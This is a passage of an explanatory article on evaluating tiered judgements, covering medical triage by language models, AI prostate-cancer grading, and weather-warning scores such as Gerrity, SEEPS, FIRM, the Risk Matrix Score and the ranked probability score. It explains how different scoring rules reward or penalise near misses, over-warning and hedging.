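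Weighted kappa can also be high when the rate of undertriage is worrying. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. Its lenient measure also counts prespecified alternative triage levels as correct.

| Model | Exact match | Exact or acceptable | Weighted kappa | High-risk cases undertriaged |
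|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 88.7% | 0.92 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 82.0% | 0.89 | 8 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 0.84 | 11 of 50 |

All three kappas fall in the "almost perfect" band, yet Grok undertriaged more than a fifth of the high-risk cases. With only 50 such cases per model, these rates are imprecise.

Agreement was much lower on 39,375 real visits to a Greek hospital. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) found a quadratic kappa of 0.467 for the best of seven models, and the models tended to overtriage. The models also predicted whether the doctors would admit each patient, and the direction of error varied widely between models. Qwen 3 had a sensitivity of about 79% and a specificity of about 57%, so it recommended many unnecessary admissions. GPT-5 Instant had a sensitivity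 below 25% and a specificity of about 85%, so it would have sent home most of the patients the doctors admitted.

### Prostate cancer grades

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. Grade group 1 is the least aggressive and grade group 5 the most. Adding benign tissue as the lowest tier makes a six-tier scale.

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* explains that many studies separate grade 1 from grades 2 to 5 because the distinction helps determine whether a patient is suited to active surveillance (regular monitoring) or to surgical removal of the prostate. Grading a grade 1 cancer as grade 2 is a one-tier error that could lead to an operation, while grading a grade 4 cancer as grade 5 is an error of the same size that doesn't cross this treatment threshold.

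The best-known test of AI grading of prostate biopsies was the PANDA challenge, a 2020 competition in which 1,290 developers built algorithms using 10,616 biopsies. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, tested 15 teams' algorithms on new biopsies. The algorithms' average quadratic kappa with specialist pathologists was 0.931 on biopsies from the hospitals that had supplied the development data, 0.862 on a set from the United States and 0.868 on another European set.

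These results showed that the algorithms broadly ranked cancers as the specialists did, but they provided much less evidence about treatment decisions. On a six-tier scale, quadratic weights give a one-tier error 96% of the credit for a correct answer, wherever the error falls on the scale. Bulten and colleagues also reported sensitivity and specificity, but for distinguishing cancer from benign tissue, not grade 1 from grade 2.

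Even those figures showed a problem that kappa had obscured. On the American biopsies, a representative algorithm detected 98.6% of cancers but correctly cleared only 75.2% of benign samples. The algorithms' main error was to grade benign tissue as grade 1, a one-tier error that would give a man without cancer a cancer diagnosis.

Bulten and colleagues compared the algorithms with 20 general pathologists on 237 of the American biopsies. Average kappa was almost the same, at 0.828 for the algorithms and 0.820 for the pathologists, but the two groups tended to make opposite errors. The algorithms missed 1.9% of cancers on average, and the pathologists missed 7.3%. The representative algorithm had a specificity of 75%, compared with 95% for the representative pathologist. Among the cancers, the algorithms tended to grade too high and the pathologists too low.

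### Newer tests of prostate grading

Later studies have tested AI graders on more varied samples, though they still rely heavily on quadratic kappa. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 10,366 tissue samples from 1,028 Swedish patients. Overall kappa was 0.86, but about 60% of the samples were benign, and the model could usually tell benign tissue from cancer. On the cancers alone, kappa fell to 0.71 in one of the study's two patient groups and 0.68 in the other.

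The model tended to give grade 1 cancers either the correct grade or one grade higher, and the higher grade puts them on the other side of the treatment threshold. Predictions for grade 3 samples were the most scattered, ranging from grade 2 to grade 5.

The same study suggests that confusing grades 1 and 2 may be less serious than the change in treatment implies. Patients whom the model placed in grade 2 died of prostate cancer at 1.27 times the rate of those in grade 1, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates for grades 3 to 5 were clearly higher. But this analysis used the model's own grades and measured deaths, not the side effects of unnecessary treatment.

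In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues tested three models on 339 slides from Iraq. Quadratic kappa averaged 0.801 between models and pathologists, and 0.799 between pathologists. They also counted "significant errors", in which a model confused benign tissue with grade 2 or higher. The best model made five on 337 slides, and the worst made 16.

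This count is useful for identifying errors with severe consequences, but it leaves out every one-tier error, including confusion between grades 1 and 2. A low rate of significant errors therefore can't show that a model is safe at that treatment threshold.

### When experts differ by a grade

The argument for near-miss credit in essay scoring also applies to pathology, because expert pathologists often disagree by a grade. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* found kappas of 0.5 and 0.4 between an AI tool and pathologists at two sites. It cites typical kappas of 0.4 to 0.5 between general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 between specialists.

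Reference grades can also be wrong. Muhammad Ali and colleagues asked a third pathologist, who had not seen the earlier grades, to re-examine the nine slides on which at least two models had made significant errors. After this review, most of the apparent errors disappeared.

But how much experts disagree depends on the cases. Ji and colleagues compared three pathologists and a model on 548 cancer samples chosen because two of the pathologists had disagreed about them. Each pathologist's average quadratic kappa with the other two was between 0.57 and 0.67, and the model's was 0.62. On 347 randomly chosen samples from the study's other group of patients, the pathologists scored 0.90 to 0.94 and the model scored 0.90. A tolerance band based on the difficult samples would be far too wide for the ordinary ones.

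One-tier errors can be harmful even when experts disagree about the correct tier. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* reports kappas between pathologists ranging from 0.30 to 0.70 and says this variation puts patients at risk of the wrong treatment. If one pathologist assigns a man's cancer grade 1 and another assigns it grade 2, he may be offered monitoring at one hospital and surgery at another.

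A fairer test compares how often the AI and a second pathologist disagree with the first at the same threshold, counting each direction separately. Suppose the two pathologists put 10 of 100 cancers on opposite sides of the line between grades 1 and 2, and each gives the higher grade in five of them. If the AI also differs from the first pathologist on 10 cancers but gives the lower grade in all 10, it moves twice as many patients from treatment to monitoring as the second pathologist does. Near-miss credit and the total number of disagreements would both hide this difference.

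Merging grades is easier to justify away from the threshold. According to the two-site evaluation, its kappas would be higher if a difference between grades 4 and 5 didn't count. Ignoring that difference would be reasonable for judging a treatment decision that is the same for both grades, but not for estimating a patient's chances of survival.

### Reporting each threshold

Researchers who study prostate scans already report results at more than one threshold. Radiologists rate suspicious areas on a five-level scale called PI-RADS, where 5 is the most suspicious. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* gives sensitivity and specificity at two cut-offs. Counting a score of 3 or more as positive follows the usual rule for ordering a biopsy and misses few cancers, while counting only 4 or more gives fewer false alarms.

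The comparison between people and AI can change a lot from one cut-off to the other. *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* gives these results for 138 suspicious areas in 91 patients:

| Score counted as positive | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | AI's specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 or more | 97% | 86% | 20% | 70% |
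| 4 or more | 90% | 81% | 70% | 78% |

At the lower cut-off, the radiologists found more cancers but raised far more false alarms. At the higher cut-off, the two were much closer, so no single accuracy figure could show both results.

Those studies vary the score that counts as a positive test, but researchers can also vary which cancers the test is supposed to find. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model based on multiparametric transrectal ultrasound*, an AI system had 82% sensitivity and 43% specificity for cancers of grade 2 or higher, and 90% sensitivity and 39% specificity for those of grade 3 or higher.

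When the assessor and the reference standard use the same tiers, each threshold applies to both. A scale with K tiers then needs K − 1 rows. For the worked table, the full report would be:

| Threshold | Cases at or above | Missed | Sensitivity | Cases below | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium or above | 50 | 10 | 80% | 50 | 12 | 76% |
| High or above | 20 | 10 | 50% | 80 | 4 | 95% |
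| Critical | 5 | 4 | 20% | 95 | 1 | 99% |

Alongside the exact accuracy of 60%, these rows show that the assessor rates cases both too high and too low at the bottom of the scale, and mostly too low at the top. The counts matter as much as the percentages because some tiers have few cases. The assessor recognized only one of five Critical cases, so a 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from about 4% to 62%.

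## Scoring a single forecast tier: methods from weather warnings

Sensitivity and specificity at each threshold show where an assessor goes wrong, but a weather service choosing between two forecasting systems usually wants a single number. Meteorologists have several ways to combine the results from all thresholds into one score. They also have to account for uncertainty, because a forecaster must name one tier but seldom knows which will occur.

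Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow's risk has a 40% chance of being Low, 25% of being Medium, 20% of being High and 15% of being Critical. To maximize exact accuracy, the forecaster should name Low, the most likely tier. To maximize within-one accuracy, the forecaster should name Medium, which has an 85% chance of earning credit, compared with 65% for Low.

A forecaster who cares only about within-one accuracy never has a reason to name the top or bottom tier, because the tier next to it earns credit in all the same cases and more. Such a forecaster could avoid Critical warnings entirely without lowering their score.

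In meteorology, a directive is a rule for turning probabilities into a single forecast, such as "name the most likely tier." A scoring function is consistent with a directive if forecasters get their best expected score by following it, so exact accuracy is consistent with naming the most likely tier. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) points out that a weather service that picks a score without stating a directive has in effect chosen one. For example, a service that scores its forecasters on within-one accuracy in effect directs them to avoid the top tier, even if it doesn't intend to.

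### Equitable scores

In 1992 the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy proposed that all constant and all random forecasts should have the same expected score. They called a score with this property equitable, and the shared value is usually set at zero. Always answering Medium, which has a within-one accuracy of 95% on the worked table, would then score zero.

With two tiers, the equitable score is the one Peirce devised for Finley's tornado forecasts, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Always warning scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and never warning scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Gilbert's rival score for the same forecasts is now called the "equitable threat score", although *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) explains that it isn't equitable.

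Gerrity extended the idea to any number of ordered tiers, also in 1992. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017), which uses Gerrity's score to check Japanese forecasts of solar flares, notes that it equals the average of Peirce's scores at the separate thresholds. For the worked table, these are

Medium or above: 0.80 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.56

High or above: 0.50 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.45

Critical: 0.20 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.19

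and their average is 0.40.

Each threshold counts equally in this average, however few cases lie above it. That makes errors about rare tiers expensive. The score can also be written as 1 minus the average charge per case, where the assessor pays a charge for every threshold at which the label and the truth fall on opposite sides. If a share q of cases lies at or above the threshold, and the scale has K tiers, the charges are

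miss = 1 / ((K − 1) × q)

false alarm = 1 / ((K − 1) × (1 − q))

| Threshold | Base rate at or above | Charge for a miss | Charge for a false alarm | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium or above | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| High or above | 20% | 1.67 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Critical | 5% | 6.67 | 0.35 | 19 |

A miss at the Critical threshold carries 19 times the penalty of a false alarm there. This ratio comes entirely from the base rate and does not account for how much harm either mistake does.

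Scores with such large penalties can also be unstable. If the assessor had recognized one more of the five Critical cases, the Gerrity score would have risen from 0.40 to 0.47. In slides on forecast verification at the US National Weather Service, Kluepfel reports that the service calculated the penalties from whichever forecasts a user selected, and that small samples gave volatile scores. Base rates from a long climate record would be steadier, but they would need to match the place and season of the forecasts.

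### The reward for over-warning

Under Gerrity's penalties, the best expected score comes from placing a forecast above a threshold whenever the chance of crossing it is higher than the base rate. The forecaster at the start of this section sees a 60% chance of Medium or above, 35% of High or above and 15% of Critical. If the base rates are those in the worked table (50%, 20% and 5%), all three chances are higher than their base rates, so the best forecast is Critical, even though the forecaster is 85% sure that Critical won't happen.

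Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, object to equitable scores partly because they encourage warnings for rare events even when the probability is low. Under such a score, a forecaster who sees a 2% chance of an event with a 1% base rate should issue a warning. About 98 in 100 such warnings would be false alarms, and the public would probably soon stop listening.

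The worked table shows the same incentive. Suppose the assessor learns nothing new about any case and leaves the Low labels alone, but moves every Medium label up to High and every High label up to Critical. Exact accuracy falls from 60% to 51%, and the number of Critical labels rises from 2 to 14, of which only 4 are right. Yet the Gerrity score rises from 0.40 to 0.62.

Some users would welcome the change, since the assessor would now catch all 20 cases that are truly High or above, instead of 10. But the Gerrity score would rise by the same amount no matter how much the extra false alarms cost.

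Gandin and Murphy, who supported equitable scores, argued that penalizing forecasts by how many tiers off they are encourages forecasters to name the near-normal tier more often than it occurs. Taggart and Loveday tested this with idealized forecasts on a scale of three equally common tiers. Forecasters who followed this penalty did overuse the middle tier, and by a lot when the future was very uncertain. But those who followed Gerrity's score, which is equitable, underused it, again most when uncertainty was high.

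Taggart and Loveday also dispute the usual description of equitable scores as giving zero to all "unskilful" forecasts. Constant forecasts have no discrimination, meaning they don't distinguish between cases, but some are better than others. In a town where it rains one day in a hundred, "no rain" is a much more useful constant forecast than "rain". They suggest that the best constant forecast, which the skill scores in the earlier sections use as their baseline, may be a more meaningful one.

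### Rainfall in wet and dry climates

Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010) introduced an equitable score called SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*. Many researchers now use it to evaluate rainfall forecasts from traditional weather models and machine-learning ones. SEEPS has three tiers: dry, light and heavy. "Dry" means no more than 0.2 millimetres in 24 hours, and the line between "light" and "heavy" varies with the local climate so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain everywhere.

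With three tiers, SEEPS is Gerrity's score in another form, so its penalties also depend on base rates. Where half of all days are dry, the penalty is 3 for forecasting light rain when heavy rain falls and 0.6 for the reverse.

Taggart and Loveday apply this to a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of a dry day, a 50% chance of light rain and a 10% chance of heavy rain. Where 30% of days are dry, the best forecast under SEEPS is "dry". Where half are dry, it is "light", and where 80% are dry, it is "heavy". In each place, the best forecast is the one that differs most from what is normal there.

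They then imagine one weather system crossing nine places with different climates. Each place has a 65% chance of some rain and a 23% chance of more than 5 millimetres. A forecaster giving the median amount would say 2.5 millimetres in all nine places. A forecaster trying to do well on SEEPS would say more than about 6 millimetres in the driest places and almost none in the wettest, and a reader would need to know the local climate to understand either forecast.

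The effect also matters for models, because developers tune them to improve their scores. According to Taggart and Loveday, SEEPS favours a model that produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

### The FIRM score

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths proposed the FIRM score (short for fixed risk multicategorical) as an alternative. It also charges for each threshold that the forecast gets wrong, but the people who run the warning service set the charges. They make two choices in advance:

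- a risk parameter, α, between 0 and 1, which sets how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm
- a weight for each threshold, which sets how much that threshold matters

Each missed threshold then adds α times its weight to the score, and each falsely crossed threshold adds (1 − α) times its weight. A correct tier scores 0, and lower scores are better. If α is 0.7, a miss adds about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm at the same threshold (0.7 / 0.3).

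These charges lead to a simple rule about when to warn. Let p be the forecaster's probability that the outcome will reach a threshold. Forecasting above the threshold is a mistake only if the outcome stays below it, so the expected charges are

forecast above = (1 − p) × (1 − α) × weight

forecast below = p × α × weight

The weight is the same on both lines and cancels out. Forecasting above is cheaper when (1 − p)(1 − α) is less than pα, which simplifies to

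p > 1 − α

When α is 0.7, the forecaster should warn if the chance is above 30%. This rule doesn't depend on the base rate, so the same probabilities lead to the same forecast in Darwin and in the desert.

The rule also gives a single answer on a scale with many thresholds. The chance of reaching a tier can't increase as the tiers get higher, so the forecaster names the highest tier whose chance of being reached is above 1 − α. Under FIRM with α at 0.7, the forecaster with a 60% chance of Medium or above, a 35% chance of High or above and a 15% chance of Critical should name High. The same beliefs lead to Low under exact accuracy, Medium under within-one accuracy and Critical under Gerrity's score.

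Since the weights cancel, they never affect which tier a forecaster should name. But they do affect the average score, so they can determine which of two forecasters ranks higher.

### Gale and storm warnings

A tutorial for scores, an open-source software package for checking forecasts, works through a marine example. In *The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score*, an imaginary service warns of gales from 34 knots and storms from 48 knots. It sets α at 0.7 and gives the gale threshold a weight of 2 and the storm threshold a weight of 1, because deciding whether to warn at all matters more than choosing between the two warnings. The charges are:

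| Forecast | No warning needed | Gale occurs | Storm occurs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gale | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Storm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Forecasting nothing before a storm misses both thresholds, so the charge is 1.4 + 0.7, or 2.1. (The tutorial prints 2.3 in that cell, which must be a slip, since it says that the two charges add up.)

The penalties for the four one-tier errors in this table are 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.4. The largest, for missing a gale, is higher than the penalty for forecasting a storm on a day that needs no warning, which is a two-tier error.

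The tutorial then simulates 10,000 wind observations and two sets of forecasts, one unbiased and one with the underlying wind speeds raised by 5%. At the shortest lead time, the raised forecasts score better (0.076 against 0.085, where lower is better) because they avoid enough misses to outweigh their additional false alarms.

Raising the forecast wind speeds improved the score because it brought the forecasts closer to the service's stated rule, which was to warn at a 30% chance. The unbiased forecasts named the tier that contained the best estimate of the wind, which usually means waiting for a chance of about 50%. Raising the speeds much further would lead to the over-warning that FIRM was supposed to prevent, and the score would get worse again.

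FIRM can also compare forecasts in different formats. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses it to compare tiered thunderstorm outlooks with forecasts that give continuous probabilities.

### FIRM on the worked table

For the 100 cases in the worked table, suppose the penalty is 0.7 for a miss and 0.3 for a false alarm, and the Medium, High and Critical thresholds have weights of 1, 2 and 4. The assessor's misses and false alarms at each threshold are the same ones counted earlier for sensitivity and specificity.

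| Threshold | Weight | Misses | False alarms | Assessor's total charge | Charge for always Medium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium or above | 1 | 10 | 12 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| High or above | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16.4 | 28.0 |
| Critical | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| Total | | | | 39.4 | 57.0 |

In the High row, for example, the assessor pays 2 × (10 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3), or 16.4. The average charge per case is 0.394 for the assessor and 0.570 for always answering Medium, which is the best constant guess under these charges. The skill is

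1 − 0.394 / 0.570 = 0.31

That is far from the within-one accuracy of 99%, and also from the assessor's skill of 0.80 on that measure. The gap comes from the 39 near misses, which FIRM penalizes at very different rates. The penalty is 0.3 for rating a Low case Medium and 2.8, more than nine times as much, for rating a Critical case High.

Each row also has its own skill score. The assessor scores 0.29 at the Medium threshold, 0.41 at the High threshold and only 0.11 at the Critical threshold, which is little better than never naming the top tier.

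Moving the Medium and High labels up a tier greatly raised the Gerrity score, but it makes the FIRM score worse, increasing the average penalty from 0.394 to 0.446. Of the 38 cases labelled Medium, 26% were truly High or above, and of the 12 labelled High, 25% were truly Critical. Both shares are below the 30% threshold for moving a label up, so the assessor was right to leave the labels unchanged.

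### A discount for near misses

FIRM has an optional discount for outcomes that only just cross a threshold, and it is a much safer form of leniency than crediting the neighbouring tier. The service chooses a discount distance in the units of the underlying quantity, such as miles per hour. The charge for a mistake then grows with the distance between the outcome and the threshold, and stops growing at the discount distance:

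miss = α × weight × the smaller of (outcome − threshold) and the discount distance

The charge for a false alarm has 1 − α in place of α, and measures how far the outcome fell short.

With a hurricane threshold of 74 miles per hour and a discount distance of 5, a tropical storm forecast is penalized a fifth as much if the storm reaches 75 as if it reaches 79. The penalty is the same at 140 as at 79, so a serious miss isn't discounted just because the forecast was in the next tier.

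The discount depends only on the outcome's distance from the threshold. A forecast of 45 for a storm that reaches 75 gets the same discount as a forecast of 73. This keeps the score consistent because the forecaster still has two options at each threshold, above or below, and the outcome determines the penalty for a mistake. Unlike near-miss credit, the discount doesn't become more likely when the forecaster moves to a middle tier.

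The discount does change the rule that the score is consistent with. Suppose there is a 35% chance that the storm will reach 75 and a 65% chance that it will stay near 50. Without a discount, a forecaster with α at 0.7 should issue a hurricane warning, because 35% is above 30%. With the discount, and a weight of 1, the expected charges are

forecast below = 0.35 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.245

forecast above = 0.65 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.975

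so the forecaster should not. A service that adopts the discount is saying that it cares less about storms that barely qualify as hurricanes, and it needs to tell its forecasters so. At the extreme, with no upper limit on the distance and α at 0.5, the best tier is the one that contains the forecaster's average expected wind speed.

This kind of discount needs a measured quantity, such as wind speed, rainfall or river height, so it doesn't suit pathologists' grades or AI capability tiers.

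### Warnings that combine severity and certainty

FIRM uses the same α at every threshold, so a severe warning requires the same probability as a mild one. Many services want to act on a smaller chance when the danger is greater. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) presents the Risk Matrix Score for these services.

For example, residents of an imaginary river town compare how bad a miss and a false alarm would be at each of three river heights. Their answers determine how likely each flood must be before the town warns of it.

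| River height | Consequence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Warn at a chance of | Warning | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Over 3 m | A low causeway floods | 1 | 50% | Yellow | 1 |
| Over 4 m | The primary school closes | 3 | 25% | Orange | 3 |
| Over 6 m | A third of the town is cut off | 4 | 20% | Red | 10 |

These rules can clash if the forecaster has to choose a single tier by checking the thresholds in order. For example, a 40% chance that the river rises above 3 metres and floods the causeway is too low for a Yellow Warning, but a 25% chance that it rises above 6 metres and breaches the levee is high enough for a Red one. Taggart and Wilke avoid the problem by having the forecaster judge each height separately. The town then issues the highest warning that qualifies, which here is Red.

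The scorer also penalises each judgement separately. If the rule is to warn at a probability of t, the penalty is t for a false alarm and 1 − t for a miss, both multiplied by the weight. For a flood of more than 6 metres, the penalty is 10 × 0.8, or 8, for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. The penalty for missing the causeway flood is only 0.5. The reasoning behind FIRM's rule applies at each height, with t in place of 1 − α, so the forecaster does best by honestly reporting whether each probability is above or below t.

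That version scores only the warnings, while the full score also depends on how certain the forecaster was. In another of their examples, forecasters in Sydney sort the chance of exceeding each rainfall total into four bands, divided at 10%, 40% and 70%. One forecaster rates more than 100 millimetres as "likely" (40% to 70%) and both more than 150 and more than 200 as "possible" (10% to 40%). The actual total is 136 millimetres.

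With every weight at 1, the forecaster receives a penalty of 0.3 for not putting the first chance above 70% and 0.1 each for putting the other two above 10%, or 0.5 in all. A forecaster who called all three "unlikely" would receive a penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 for the first total and none for the others.

The severity categories must be cumulative, such as "severe or worse". Taggart and Wilke show why with the example of a service that warns when the chance of rain in a category is at least 10%. One forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If the service looks at each category on its own, only the second forecast triggers a warning, although the first gives a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse.

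They tested the score on a million simulated days of a heat-warning service. Simulated forecasters with better information scored better, and so did those who followed the service's rules. Two had the same information as the best forecaster but scored worse because their probability thresholds were too low or too high. *The Risk Matrix Score*, another tutorial for the scores package, includes a smaller simulation. In it, the average penalty was 0.066 for a forecaster who knew the season and the large weather systems, 0.192 for one who knew only the season, and 0.396 for one who never warned.

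Multiplying likelihood by severity gives no such guarantee, which Taggart and Wilke regard as the essence of Cox's criticism of risk matrices.

### Choosing the charges and observing the outcome

Someone has to choose α and the weights, and that choice can change which set of labels scores better. In the worked table, moving every label up a tier raises the assessor's average charge from 0.394 to 0.490 when α is 0.7, but lowers it from 0.416 to 0.340 when α is 0.8. The two sets of labels tie when a miss is weighted about 3.1 times as heavily as a false alarm. To tell which set is better, a clinic has to judge whether its own ratio is above or below 3.1, because no scoring method can determine that ratio for it.

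Setting α to 0.5 and all the weights to 1 is still a choice, because it treats a missed Critical case and a needless Critical warning as equally bad, which few services would agree with. The penalty becomes half the number of tiers between forecast and outcome, as with linear weights in kappa, and the best forecast becomes the median tier. The assessor's skill would then be 0.45 instead of 0.31.

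Different weights can also reverse a ranking of forecasters. Taggart and Wilke scored rainfall forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, against readings from 177 rain gauges. Among forecasts issued on the morning of 17 December, a European system did better than an Australian one when all nine combinations of severity and probability counted equally. The Australian system did better when only the lowest combination counted. One day of rain is far too little evidence to rank the two systems. Taggart and Wilke advise services to set the weights before any evaluation and, ideally, to tell forecasters what they are.

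A single α also has to represent many people. A false flood alarm may cost a shopkeeper a day's income and a retired neighbour almost nothing. Asking residents, as the imaginary town did, gives a defensible compromise, but Taggart and Wilke acknowledge that services still need better ways to do this.

FIRM's independence from base rates also has a drawback. For a very rare event, a forecaster may never be more than 30% sure, and the best policy is then never to warn. The forecaster gets the same score as the constant guess, even if the days with a 10% chance really are ten times as dangerous as the rest. An equitable score would reward that early knowledge, so it can still help researchers check whether a forecasting method has picked up any signal.

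All of these scores need a reliable record of what happened. Parts of inland Queensland had so few gauges that nobody could check the forecast of heavy rain there. Warnings about impact are even harder to check. The UK Met Office bases its warning levels on expected disruption and danger to life. According to Taggart and Wilke, it checks them only subjectively, after a recent attempt at a more objective method ran into difficulties. A successful warning can look like a false alarm if people leave in time and nobody is hurt.

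A single tier also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. When α is 0.7, a 31% chance of a storm and a 95% chance lead to the same warning, and to the same penalty if no storm comes. The two forecasts can be distinguished only by scoring the probabilities themselves.

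## Scoring probabilities spread over tiers

Forecasters can show how sure they are by giving a probability for every tier. For example, a forecaster might give Low a 10% chance, Medium 60%, High 25% and Critical 5%, instead of just naming Medium. The scorer then needs a rule for turning these probabilities and the outcome into a score. A badly chosen rule encourages forecasters to report probabilities that differ from what they believe.

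### When honesty doesn't pay

Within-one accuracy gives forecasters no reason to name the top or bottom tier, even when those two are the likeliest. Suppose a volcano will probably either calm down or erupt violently, and a forecaster gives Low and Critical a 40% chance each, and Medium and High 10% each. Naming Medium or High has a 60% chance of earning credit, compared with 50% for Low or Critical. A forecaster trying to earn credit would therefore warn people living near the volcano of a tier that he or she gives only a 10% chance.

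Collecting probabilities doesn't solve this if the scorer keeps the tolerance band. Suppose the score is the total probability the forecaster placed within one tier of the outcome. The honest forecast scores 0.52 on average, but splitting the probability evenly between Medium and High scores 0.60.

Removing the tolerance band isn't always enough. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus describes a naive rule under which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome. Someone who is 80% sure of an event has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if they report 80%, but 0.80 if they report 100%.

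A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. Misreporting can still improve a forecaster's score on one question by luck, but the forecaster can't expect to gain from it.

### Three proper scores

The oldest of the common proper scores is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. If p is the probability given to a tier, and o is 1 for the tier that occurred and 0 for the others, then

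Brier score = the sum of (p − o)² over all tiers

The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the tier that occurred:

log score = −ln(probability of the outcome)

Statisticians call such a score local. A third option, the ranked probability score (RPS), takes the order of the tiers into account. Edward Epstein, another meteorologist, introduced it in 1969. It turns the forecast into a yes/no question at each threshold ("will the outcome be at or above this tier?") and adds up the squared errors:

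RPS = the sum of (P − O)² over all thresholds

Here P is the forecast probability of reaching the threshold, and O is 1 if the outcome reached it and 0 if not. For all three scores, lower is better and a perfect forecast scores 0.

Suppose the forecast is 10% Low, 60% Medium, 25% High and 5% Critical, and the outcome is High. The Brier score is

0.10² + 0.60² + (0.25 − 1)² + 0.05² = 0.935

and the log score is −ln(0.25), or 1.386. These are the terms of the RPS:

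| Question | Forecast | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Medium or above? | 90% | Yes | 0.0100 |
| High or above? | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
| Critical? | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| RPS | | | 0.5025 |

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the middle question, where the forecaster gave only a 30% chance to something that happened.

Some researchers divide the RPS by the number of thresholds, which gives 0.1675 here. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) does this. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which scores language models on four ordered confidence labels, uses the plain sum. A reader comparing two papers has to check which version each uses.

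Each squared error in the table is a Brier score for a yes/no question. (Brier's original formula gives twice as much on such questions, because it counts the error once for "yes" and once for "no", so most people now keep only one of the two terms.) That also makes it easy to see why the RPS is proper. If a forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is q but reports r, the expected squared error is

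q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first part of the result doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when r equals q. An honest report therefore minimizes the result at every threshold, and so also minimizes the sum across thresholds.

### Closeness without a reward for hedging

The RPS gives credit for closeness, as within-one accuracy does, but it doesn't reward a forecaster for hedging towards the middle. These are the expected scores for the volcano forecaster:

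| Score | Honest forecast | Half Medium, half High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability within one tier (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.66 | 1.30 |
| Logarithmic (lower is better) | 1.19 | Infinite |
| RPS (lower is better) | 0.73 | 1.05 |

The hedged forecast has an infinite log score because it assigns zero probability to Low and Critical, which the forecaster expects to occur 80% of the time.

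Small changes to a proper score can make it reward hedging again. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the RPS implicitly favors symmetric forecasts. If the outcome is Medium, for example, a forecast of 25% Low, 50% Medium and 25% High scores 0.125, while one of 50% Low and 50% Medium scores 0.25, even though both give the true tier a 50% chance and put the rest one tier away.

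The review describes an alternative, from Galdran's *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023), that adds up the absolute errors at the thresholds and then squares the total. The two forecasts for a Medium outcome then tie. But this version isn't proper, because the volcano forecaster would expect a lower penalty for the forecast split between Medium and High than for the honest one (1.85 versus 2.14, leaving out a constant divisor).

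### The case for counting distance

Most support for distance-sensitive scores rests on the idea that some wrong answers are less wrong than others. In 1970, Allan Murphy recommended using the RPS at least alongside the Brier score when outcomes have an order. In *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009) built families of strictly proper scores that account for distance and measure a forecast against a chosen baseline.

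The argument became a dispute in football forecasting. *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (Constantinou and Fenton, 2012) pointed out that a match has three ordered results. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal to draw and two to win, so a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. The paper found nine earlier studies that had tested football forecasts with an explicit scoring rule, and none of those rules took the order into account.

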